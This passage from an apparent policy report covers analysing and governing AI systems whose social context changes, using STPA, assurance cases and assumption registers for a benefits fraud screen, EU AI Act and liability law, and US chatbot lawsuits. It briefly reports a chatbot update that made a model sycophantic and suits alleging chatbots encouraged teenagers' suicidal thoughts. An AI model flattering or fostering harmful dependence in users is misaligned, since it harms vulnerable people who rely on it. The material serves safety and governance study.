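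They begin with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system will not accept. A loss need not be an injury. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to the ethics of AI, includes loss of fairness. For the fraud screen, the analysts might list honest claimants being unable to pay their rent, public money going to fraudsters, and people no longer claiming benefits they are entitled to. They then name the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the agency has stopped paying an honest person.

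Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. At the agency, managers write the rule for suspending payments, the software flags claims, officers suspend payments and investigators find out who is guilty. If investigators record their findings only in each claimant's file, the diagram will show that the managers never learn how often a flag is right.

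In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. They take each order a controller can give and ask whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller gives it, fails to give it, mistimes it or carries it on for too long. For an officer's power to suspend payments, they might write:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The officer does not take it | A proven fraudster goes on receiving money |
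| The officer takes it | An honest claimant loses their income |
| The officer takes it too early | Payments stop before anyone has investigated |
| The officer keeps it up too long | Payments stay suspended after an investigator has cleared the claimant |

The last step is to find causal scenarios, which are reasons someone would take an unsafe action. An officer might suspend an honest person's payments because they believe a flag usually means fraud. When the agency approved the screen, two flags in three did mean fraud. This belief is a social assumption, which the analysts can turn into a requirement: managers must see each month what share of flagged cases investigators uphold, and officers must not suspend payments because of a flag alone if that share is low.

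They only had to ask what an officer must believe for the rule to make sense, without predicting that the agency would introduce identity checks and that fraud would fall. This has an advantage over trying to list everything that might change, because many possible changes could make the same few beliefs false.

A controller acts on a picture of the world, which Leveson calls its process model. She argues that accidents often happen when this model does not match the world. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of the families went into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe writes that the authorities' process model should have included what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health, and that analysts would then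 have found the hazard naturally. This is easier to say in hindsight, because an agency that sees its claimants mainly as suspects may leave their losses out in the first step of the analysis, and the later steps will not add them.

### What trials of STPA on AI systems found

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), on a product that makes pictures from written descriptions. In FMEA, engineers ask how each step of a process could go wrong, then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who built or tested such products. They then applied both methods to three parts of the work.

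| Part of the work | Failures listed with FMEA | Unsafe control actions listed with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker using the product | 11 | 9 |

Neither list was meant to be complete, so the totals do not show which method is better. With both methods, the researchers noticed that a filter that removes non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product might not recognise words used by artists from those groups. FMEA also led to an entry about a filter that misses offensive prompts because nobody has updated it. Engineers can therefore find some context shifts without STPA.

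STPA also identified possible problems between teams. The staff responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use, and the product team might never see what the output filter blocks. Testing the image model would not reveal either problem. Such problems also make an organisation slow to react when its surroundings change.

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, applied STPA to scores that US doctors and pharmacists use to judge whether a patient is likely to misuse prescription drugs. In an informal search, they found that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) used machine learning for such scores. The team of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA specialist had no access to the software, so they worked from manuals, laws, training documents and earlier research.

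The states wanted to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score was designed to reduce drug diversion, which includes selling prescribed drugs or using them for purposes the doctor did not intend. The scheme therefore depended on the assumption that less diversion means fewer deaths. Jatho and colleagues concluded that the scores might have the opposite effect, for instance if patients who are refused a prescription buy more dangerous drugs on the street. Comparing the score with its design target would not have exposed this assumption. The assumption may have been false from the start, so the case is evidence that STPA can find social assumptions, but not that it can predict which ones will fail later.

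*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months analysing the reliability of a service. Google judged that the same analysis, done at the outset, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is some evidence of practical benefits, but Google was assessing its own trial in hindsight, and reliability problems are easier to recognise than most social harms.

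Some people who build AI systems find the method hard to use. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports the views of 30 practitioners, who liked starting from people and their values but had trouble drawing a control structure for a machine-learning model. Social scientists and ethicists among them said choosing which losses to prevent requires a deeper analysis of values than the method provides.

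STPA also takes time. In the image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of a single part and still did not cover everything. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the method's cost, not its value, as the obstacle to using it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes having language models do some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* examines the risks of this by applying STPA to an analysis tool that uses a language model. It found hazards such as a tampered description that steers the results and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors. A language model may also be better at listing widely discussed risks than at noticing a local change, such as a city closing a helpline.

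Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened yet. They compared their findings with published research, which can confirm known problems but not new ones. A better test would be to keep the list of predicted failures, follow the product for several years and count how many of the harms it caused were on the list.

### Assurance cases with the context written down

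A hazard analysis lists ways a system could do harm, but someone still has to argue that the system is acceptable despite them. An assurance case sets out that argument and its evidence for a stated use in a stated context. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three components: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, which consists of trustworthy facts such as test results; and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

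The fraud screen's case might look like this, with the context in a row of its own:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Officers can suspend payments when the screen flags a claim without doing unacceptable harm to honest people |
| Context | Between 6 and 15 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and investigators decide each flagged case within two weeks |
| Argument | In this range, most flagged claimants are guilty, and the others soon get their money back |
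| Evidence | The screen's test results, a sample of investigated claims, and records of how long investigations take |

When the fraud rate is 6 per cent, 53 per cent of flagged claimants are guilty, and when it is 15 per cent, 76 per cent are. Once identity checks cut the rate to 1 per cent, the context is false and the argument fails, although the test results are as good as before. Without the context row, a reviewer who reread the case would find the same claim and evidence, and might well approve it again.

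A second assumption in that row is about how fast investigators work, not about the software. If the agency dismissed half its investigators, cases could take months, and an honest person might lose a home while waiting. Because the assumption is listed, the finance department has a reason to tell the people who run the screen before cutting those jobs.

According to Lee and colleagues, engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power can usually leave a safety case alone until the next design change or certification. A safety case for AI can go out of date sooner, because many organisations build applications on another company's model, which the supplier may change without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore propose connecting a safety case's claims to live measurements, and keeping checked cases in a registry where oversight bodies can compare versions. They mostly stress changes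 in the model, but an agency could also connect its case to the monthly fraud rate.

### When the "defined scope" no longer fits

In 2025, Kapusta and colleagues proposed a US defence framework that uses its definition of assurance as the most important claim in every assurance case. That claim covers a system only while it operates "within its defined scope".

The claim therefore has the form "if the system is within its scope, then it is acceptable". Such a claim does not become false when the system leaves its scope, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to accept the system. Similarly, a ladder may be safe on level ground, but that is no reason to climb it on a slope. If fraud falls, the effect on the claim depends on how the agency wrote the scope.

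| Scope of the fraud screen | When fraud falls from 10 to 1 per cent | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New benefit claims, while 6 to 15 per cent of them are fraudulent | The screen is outside its scope | The claim may still be true, but it no longer supports using the screen |
| New benefit claims | The screen is still within its scope | The claim is false, because most suspensions now fall on honest people |

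A narrow scope lets anyone who checks the fraud rate see the change. It is also inconvenient, because the system will fall outside it more often. Managers who depend on the system may be tempted to widen the documented scope without asking whether the old evidence still applies.

In their framework, Kapusta and colleagues make assurance after release depend on three conditions: the system stays within its scope, it remains effective, and its risks remain acceptable. An agency that checked the last condition could find the harm even with the broader scope. They also call for an organisation to monitor its operating environment, collect new regulations and feedback from affected people, and review what it collects.

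Under the framework, an organisation must reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes to the system, and when it identifies risks it may not have anticipated. A change in society leads to an early reassessment only if someone recognises it as a risk. Otherwise, the organisation doesn't reassess the system until the next regular date. Kapusta and colleagues let each organisation choose the interval, the assessment methods and the acceptable level of risk. This flexibility lets programmes for drones and office software use the same framework, but two agencies could follow it faithfully and give honest claimants very different protection.

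They say users will need more detail to apply the framework. They report no trial, so there is no evidence yet that the conditions would catch a context shift in practice.

### MITRE's process and the hospital robot

MITRE's process, which the defence framework draws on, has had some practical trials. Robbins and colleagues describe four steps, in which assessors identify what needs assurance, estimate and rank the risks, test the important ones, and reduce or otherwise manage them. They record the work in an assurance plan, which the organisation keeps up to date for as long as it uses the system.

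*The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 50 documents on AI assurance and reduced them to 66 specific needs in 11 categories, such as being accurate, accessible or open to audit. A housing office could use this list as a reminder to ask whether its software treats tenants fairly, but the list doesn't include facts about particular tenants, such as older tenants' preference for the telephone.

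Two parts of the assurance plan matter most for context shifts. The change-management protocol specifies which changes to the system or its operating environment require the organisation to repeat the process. The monitoring protocol specifies who will monitor the system and how. The housing office could have specified that any change to how tenants report problems requires a new assessment. The decision to close the helpline would then have triggered a review of the repair software before the helpline closed.

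MITRE tried the process on five systems, in what Robbins and colleagues call lightweight, rapid investigations. They describe one system in detail, a prototype hospital robot. A clinician gives it a task, and it finds the right patient, measures vital signs with a camera and adds them to the medical record. The team treated acceptance by patients and staff as something that needed assurance, so its investigation also covered behaviour that was merely annoying or wasteful.

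The two hazards that stood out early were that the robot might mistake one patient for another or get lost. The team changed the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely failures, and added a separate positioning system, much like indoor GPS, to check the robot's location. When they repeated the process on the completed robot, they found 58 risks. After tests offline, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants, they judged these risks adequately controlled but saw room for improvement.

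The pilot is reasonable evidence that the process can improve a design before release, but it provides little evidence about later change. The team wrote down how to monitor the robot and manage changes over its life but did not carry out those measures. Their example of a change-management plan consists of reviews and tests before anyone alters the robot, whereas the process also calls for a list of changes in the robot's surroundings.

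Suppose a ward adopts the robot and nurses gradually stop visiting patients whose readings are normal. They may miss a patient who is confused or in pain, because the camera does not measure either condition. The robot has not changed, so no review of its software would begin. To find out whether the plan catches this problem, a hospital would have to use the robot long enough for the nurses' habits to change and record whether anyone noticed.

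### Testing people and society as well as the model

An assessor can look for some of these effects before a product spreads. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes evaluation at three layers. Its example is misinformation, and the same layers fit the fraud screen.

| Layer | Misinformation from a chatbot | The fraud screen |
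|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the chatbot produce false statements? | How many fraudulent and honest claims does the screen flag? |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the false statements, given how the product labels them? | Do officers treat a flag as proof? |
| Systemic impact | Does the public lose trust in shared sources of information? | Do people who are entitled to benefits stop claiming them? |

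A good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at the next. A chatbot that is rarely wrong may mislead more people than an unreliable one, because its users stop checking its answers. A chatbot that makes many mistakes may do little damage if its users are professional fact-checkers. Weidinger and colleagues say that capability tests can give early warning of harm but cannot show whether it will happen, since that depends on who uses a system and why.

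In 2023 they found that capability tests were the main way to evaluate the safety of generative AI. Since then, researchers have done more at the second layer. In 2024 NIST began a programme called ARIA that combines model tests, deliberate attempts to make an application misbehave, and field tests in which people use the application in realistic conditions. Its pilot used modest tasks such as planning meals and discussing television shows without giving away the plot. Such field tests can show how people react to an application, but they involve too few people to show how it would affect a society.

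OpenAI and MIT's 2025 study of emotional use included a trial that followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. That is long enough to observe some changes in habit, but too short to show whether people's friendships weaken over several years. Later in 2025, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance. These tests concern a human problem, but they largely grade the model's replies, so they belong mostly to the capability layer.

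Evidence at the systemic layer usually arrives late. Bommasani and colleagues needed the vendor's records to study repeated rejection in hiring, and their study appeared years after the applications it covered. The studies of cover letters on Freelancer.com also appeared after employers and applicants had changed their behaviour.

These examples show that evaluation at the outer layers is possible, but not how common it is. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few approaches to evaluating AI examine both how an organisation built a system and what results it produced, and that most focus on technical staff. Testing how people interact with a system is now an established kind of research that some developers take part in, but testing its effects on society before release is still rare.

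Part of the reason is that a company can test a chatbot's replies in an afternoon but cannot observe ten years of use before it sells the product. Small trials and simulations can reduce the uncertainty, as the navigation studies did, but somebody still has to check what happens after release.

### An assumption register for the fraud screen

In a 2015 article, Leveson proposed checking the assumptions behind a system's safety with leading indicators, which are warnings that appear before an accident. She argued that engineers should derive the indicators from each system's own assumptions and watch for signs that an assumption has failed or is weakening. Companies often instead count the same things at every site, such as overdue repairs.

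She took several terms from assumption-based planning, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A *shaping action* helps keep an assumption true, such as training officers to read the file before they suspend a payment. A *hedging action* prepares for the possibility that the assumption will fail, such as a fund that pays claimants while they appeal. A *signpost* is an event that should prompt a review of the assumption. The agency planned its identity checks, so it could have made their launch date a signpost and had staff review the screen before fraud fell.

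An entry in the agency's register of assumptions might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | At least half of the people whom the screen flags have committed fraud |
| Indicator | The number of cases that investigators uphold out of 100 flagged cases chosen at random each month |
| Threshold | Fewer than 50 |
| Owner | The head of payments, who has the power to change the suspension rule |
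| Response | Stop suspending payments because of a flag alone, check 100 unflagged claims at random, and decide within a month whether to adjust or replace the screen |

The indicator reaches its threshold when the screen flags as many honest people as fraudsters. If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, that happens when:

0.9p = 0.05(1 − p), so p = 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 per cent

Out of 1,000 claims, the screen then flags about 47 fraudulent ones and 47 honest ones, so the alarm would sound long before fraud fell to 1 per cent.

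When two-thirds of flagged people are guilty, the probability that investigators uphold fewer than 50 of the 100 sampled cases is less than one in a thousand, so false alarms will be rare. If the true share has fallen to 40 per cent, the alarm will fail to sound in only about 3 per cent of months.

Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose fraud falls by one percentage point a month and each investigation takes three months. Fraud reaches 5.3 per cent after nearly five months, but investigators don't finish the cases flagged then until three months later, when fraud is down to about 2.3 per cent and seven in ten of the people the screen flags are honest. The agency could also track the share of all claims that the screen flags, which it can count the same day. That share would fall from 13.5 to about 9.5 per cent by the time fraud reached 5.3 per cent.

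Neither indicator shows why the numbers have changed. Fraudsters learning to avoid the screen can trigger the same alarm, so the response includes the random check of unflagged claims. An agency that responded by switching off the screen without this check could make matters worse.

The threshold is also a judgement about fairness. A limit of one half means the agency accepts suspending up to one honest person for each fraudster. Claimants might demand that nine in ten flagged people be guilty. This screen would have failed that standard on the day it was approved, because it could meet it only if a third of all claims were fraudulent. Writing the threshold down before release at least makes the agency state how many mistakes it will accept, before it depends on the software.

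Who is responsible for the monthly figure matters as much as the figure itself. A data analyst may see it first but lack the authority to stop suspensions. Similarly, the experts who thought the new ChatGPT model "felt" slightly off had no way to block its release. The person responsible could also have a reason to ignore the alarm, for instance if ministers reward the agency for suspending many payments. Sending the figure to someone outside the agency as well would make the alarm harder to ignore.

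### What different kinds of monitoring can reveal

The register covers assumptions that somebody has written down. After release, organisations also have more general sources of information, each of which leaves out different things.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drift monitor | A change in the data that go into or come out of a system, sometimes within hours | A change in what the data mean, if the data look the same |
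| Complaints and appeals | Harm that nobody predicted, described by the people it affects | People who do not know that software affected them, or who have given up |
| Incident database | Failures that have already happened to other organisations | Harm that nobody reports, and how often any kind of harm occurs |
| Usage study | New users, purposes and habits | Whether a new use does harm, and what happens to people who are not users |

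A drift monitor suits the early stage of the fall in fraud because the number of flags changes at once. Appeals would take longer to show a pattern, but they could reveal something missing from the register, such as a suspension letter available only in English. A study of how officers work might find that they have stopped reading files since the screen arrived, which neither the number of flags nor an honest claimant's appeal would show directly.

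Incident databases are more useful for deciding what to check than for measuring how common a harm is. The AI Incident Database draws heavily on news reports, so it mostly contains dramatic cases and cases that journalists could find. If it lists ten wrongful suspensions of payments one year and 20 the next, the harm may have doubled, twice as many agencies may be using software to suspend payments, or reporters may have become more interested. But a single report that officials in another country suspended honest people's payments is enough reason for an agency to check its own suspensions.

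It also matters whether the sources are independent of one another. In the housing office, complaints were both the software's data and the way tenants could report its mistakes, so closing the helpline damaged both. A small random survey of homes would not have depended on who complained.

### What these methods still miss

A register covers only the assumptions that someone thought to include. Several people with different backgrounds will usually think of more, and Jatho and colleagues say that having a sociologist on the team helped in both of their STPA studies, though the sociologist was on the team for only one. No team can know how much it has left out, so complaints, surveys and conversations with front-line staff are necessary even when every indicator in the register looks normal.

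An indicator can miss harm that builds slowly. Suppose the agency compares each year's share of upheld cases with the year before and sounds an alarm if it drops by ten percentage points. If the share falls by six points a year from 67 per cent, no alarm sounds, yet after three years fewer than half of flagged people are guilty. A fixed threshold avoids this mistake, provided nobody lowers it to match recent results. The colliery managers made the same kind of adjustment without noticing when they came to regard poor output as the natural level.

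Some of the necessary data may belong to another company. The agency can count upheld cases itself, but it may not be able to find out whether its supplier has changed the model or whether other agencies have seen the same fall. Kim and colleagues note that outside assessors may lack access to critical information, while assessors inside a company have a conflict of interest. A contract can require a supplier to share data, though small organisations have little power to negotiate such a requirement.

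Staff time limits how many assumptions an organisation can track. If checking one unflagged claim takes four hours, checking a sample of 100 takes one investigator ten weeks. An agency might do this after an alarm, but not every month for each of 50 assumptions. It makes sense to spend the most time on assumptions whose failure would quickly do serious harm, and to track the others through signs that are quicker to check.

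Many assurance schemes also leave out the people furthest from the product. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) finds that current practice concentrates on harm to individuals at or after the point of use. The paper is mainly about harm that occurs earlier, such as in mining and badly paid data work, but the same focus would lead an agency to count wrongful suspensions and overlook a neighbourhood where people have stopped applying for help.

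The biggest gap is the lack of evidence that any of these methods reduces harm. Kim and colleagues found that most existing approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable and effective. They tried their own approach on a tool that labels business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The trials revealed specific problems in both systems, which is encouraging. Kim and colleagues don't claim that a better process caused better outcomes, and say that showing this would take long studies across several fields.

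Researchers could test assumption registers by recruiting 40 benefit offices that use the same fraud screen, giving a register to 20 of them chosen at random, and counting how many honest people lose their payments in each group and for how long. Staff using the registers would need the power to stop suspensions, or the study would measure only how well the offices keep records.

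## What the law does about compliant systems that cause harm

Staff at a benefits agency may lack the power to stop a harmful system, but a regulator may have it, even if the system meets every rule. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has an article on such systems, entitled "Compliant AI systems which present a risk".

### Article 82 of the AI Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and deciding who receives public benefits. The fraud screen would probably count as high-risk, because officers use it to decide whether to withhold benefits. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work.

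The European Commission's *Article 82* gives the official text of the rule, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*, on a law firm's website, gives the text of the evaluation that comes first. Together they set out this procedure:

1. A national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, and evaluates it.
2. The authority consults the relevant public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission.
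3. It finds that the system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest.
4. It orders the operator to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk, and may set a deadline.
5. The provider or other operator corrects every affected system it has supplied in the EU.
6. The member state informs the Commission, which decides whether the measure is justified and can propose others.

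The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance defines a risky product as one that could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable, given its intended purpose or the normal and reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Those conditions can change after approval, so a fraud screen could be acceptable when most of the people it flags are guilty but present a risk later, when most are honest. The authority does not have to show that anybody broke a rule or altered the system.

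"Operator" includes deployers as well as providers. An authority could therefore probably order the agency to stop suspending payments based on a flag alone, even if the supplier's code stayed the same. For some systems, the authority is the Commission's AI Office, including many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms.

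Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, which usually excludes navigation apps and general chatbots. Separately, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, including recommender systems, at least once a year. Platforms must do this even if their software hasn't changed, so the assessments could reveal a social change.

### What providers and deployers must watch for

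A provider's duties depend heavily on how it describes its product. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the provider's brochure promotes the fraud screen for every kind of benefit, the provider can't easily claim later that it meant only housing benefit.

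The Act also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, an officer might treat a flag as proof of guilt, against the instructions. Under Article 9, a provider must consider the foreseeable risks of both intended use and such misuse. It must also consider other risks that come to light after release, even if it could not have predicted them at the start.

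This information comes from post-market monitoring. activeMind.legal's *Article 72* reproduces the rule that providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate its continuous compliance. This duty can help the honest claimants even though the screen still meets its contract, because compliance under the Act includes keeping risk management up to date. A supplier could be in breach if it did nothing after learning that most suspensions fell on honest people. The authority could then use its ordinary powers against non-compliant systems and would not need Article 82.

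But the supplier may not learn this, because the agency holds the results of investigations. Article 26 therefore requires the agency, as deployer, to suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority if it has reason to think that using the screen as instructed may present a risk. Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and update the assessment when the facts in it change. A large fall in fraud would be a good reason to update it.

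Nobody can yet tell whether monitoring plans will track facts like the fraud rate. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers suit monitoring to their organisation.

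### Whether a change in society reopens the assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For most systems on the list of sensitive uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It must repeat the process after a *substantial modification*, which is a change to the system after release that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

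A change in society alone therefore does not trigger a new conformity assessment, because it is not a change to the AI system.

| What happens to the fraud screen | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| Fraud falls from 10 to 1 per cent of claims | No, because the system is the same |
| The supplier retrains the model within limits set out in the first assessment | Probably not |
| The supplier installs a new model that the first assessment did not foresee | Yes, if it affects compliance |
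| The agency adapts the screen to choose applicants for jobs | Probably, because the intended purpose has changed |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a hypothetical example close to the first row. A hospital uses one program to estimate how risky surgery will be for each patient, and another to raise an alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The second program sets looser alarm thresholds for patients whom the first rates as low-risk. The supplier of the first program then updates it with data on more recent patients, following a plan declared in advance. The ratings become more accurate, but the second program may perform worse because it was validated on the old ratings. The second program has not been changed, and the update to the first is probably not a substantial modification.

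If the definition fits poorly when a neighbouring program changes, it fits even worse when people's behaviour changes. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The centre says the views are the author's own.

Schnurr also points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad assessment saves work later, because more changes will count as foreseen. But it requires the provider to show at the start that the system is acceptable in more situations, which may be difficult if nobody has tested it in those situations.

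A change in how a system is used can have a larger legal effect than a change in social conditions. If a company adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Schnurr finds the law less clear when personnel staff only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

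| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 82 and most of the Act's general provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

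The first date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*, an online copy of the rule, and the others come from the Omnibus. As of early October 2026, no later amendment appears to have changed these dates, and no authority appears to have used Article 82. This is expected because the Omnibus delayed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so authorities have little to apply Article 82 to before December 2027.

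Many systems will stay exempt from the Act's high-risk rules for longer, because the rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a company that sells one unit before that date may keep selling the same model without meeting the rules. This rule therefore gives the least protection when harm comes from a change in society rather than in the system's design. For example, a supplier might first sell a hiring program to private employers in November 2027. By 2035, applicants may write and behave so differently that the program rejects most of the good ones, but it would still be exempt if its design had not changed. On a plain reading, Article 82 would not apply either, because the exemption covers the whole Act except its bans.

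Lawmakers can also respond by changing the standard. The Omnibus justifies its new bans by citing "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of AI to make sexual images of real people. The bans apply to old and new systems and take effect 28 months after the Act entered into force. That is quick for legislation, but some people's pictures are already circulating.

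### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

An Article 82 order removes a risk but doesn't compensate anybody. People already harmed may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

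A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, whether it continues to learn, which safety rules apply, and whether a regulator has intervened. An Article 82 order could therefore support a claim. Complying with safety rules helps the manufacturer, but it is a full defence only if a legal requirement caused the defect. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume the product was defective.

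The most important provision for context shifts sets the time at which a court judges the product. A court normally judges a ladder as of when the manufacturer put it on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product, the court judges it as of when that control ends, and control includes the ability to supply software updates. A chatbot that runs on its maker's computers may never leave that control.

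Suppose a company launches a chatbot in 2027 as a homework helper, and by 2030 many teenagers confide in it when they are in despair. If the company can still update the chatbot, a court could judge it by the safety that the public had a right to expect in 2030. Under a rule that considered only the safety expected at launch, the later change in use might not have counted. Under the directive, a product does not become defective merely because a better one, or a better update, appears.

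Continuing control also weakens two defences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, but not if the cause was software, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control. The other defence applies when scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, and it covers the whole period of control. For example, research published in 2029 on teenagers' reliance on chatbots would make this defence much harder to use in 2030.

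It is less clear whether a local social fact, such as a city closing its helpline, counts as scientific or technical knowledge. Courts have not yet had to decide this. Member states may exclude the defence in some cases.

The directive also leaves out many of the harms that context shifts cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability on their own. An honest claimant who fell behind on rent because of the fraud screen could not recover the money under the directive, though one who developed a recognised psychological illness might have a claim. The directive also does not treat information itself as a product, so lawyers may dispute whether a chatbot's harmful reply is a software defect or only bad information. In 2025 the Commission withdrew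 a separate proposal that would have made some other legal claims involving AI easier to prove.

### Compliance and foreseeability in US law

Courts in the United States usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence that a product was reasonably safe, but the jury can still disagree. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, takes this position. Safety regulations often set only a minimum, and they can be out of date or fail to cover the danger that caused the injury.

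A practice can become unreasonable even when the equipment stays the same. In 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Their crews missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no working radio receivers. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, and no law required them to. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the owners liable, because suitable radios had become cheap and forecasts were available. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that courts must decide what is required. The case concerned industry custom, but the same reasoning limits the protection a company gets from complying with old regulations.

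Some states make an exception for products that met federal safety standards, presuming they are not defective unless the claimant proves otherwise. Federal law can also override state claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of certain medical devices blocks state claims that would impose different requirements. Most chatbots and hiring programs have no comparable federal approval.

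Claimants must show that the company should have foreseen the general kind of harm, though not the exact events. Courts commonly judge a design by what was foreseeable at the time of sale, which favours the company if society changed unexpectedly afterwards. In many states, a claimant who challenges a design must also show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk.

Many states partly fill this gap with a duty to warn after sale. It applies when a reasonable seller would warn users, given how serious the danger is, whether the seller can identify them, and how much the warning would cost. An online service can usually reach all its users the same day, whereas a company that sold ladders for cash thirty years ago may be unable to find its customers. But warning users may not protect other people, such as the residents of a street that a navigation app has filled with traffic.

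### Chatbots and recommender systems in court

Companies that run online services have two further defences in the United States. Section 230 of a 1996 law generally protects them from liability as publishers of what other people post, and the First Amendment protects speech. Claimants therefore tend to blame a product's design instead of particular messages.

| Case | What the claimants alleged | Outcome |
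|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida | A chatbot's design contributed to a 14-year-old boy's suicide | In May 2025 a judge let most claims proceed; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, California | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old boy's suicidal thoughts and dependence | The family sued in August 2025; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| *Patterson v. Meta*, New York | Recommendation algorithms helped radicalise the gunman who killed ten people in Buffalo in 2022 | An appeals court dismissed the claims by three votes to two in July 2025 |
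| *K.G.M. v. Meta*, California | Addictive design on Instagram and YouTube harmed a young woman's mental health | In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million |

Only the jury in the last case made findings on whether a company's conduct had caused harm. It found that both companies were negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms, and that they had failed to warn users. Half of the $6 million was punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal. TikTok and Snap, which the claimant had also sued, settled before the trial. The verdict does not bind other courts, but lawyers watched it closely because thousands of similar claims were pending.

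In *Garcia*, the judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to rule at that stage that its output was protected speech. Both decisions were about whether the case could continue. The case settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

The complaint in *Raine* concerns GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI's April 2025 update made sycophantic. OpenAI answered that the boy had violated its terms by misusing ChatGPT, and it disputes that its product caused his death. A company can forbid a use and still expect it to happen, so the terms do not settle whether such use was foreseeable. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance could be relevant to what it should have foreseen.

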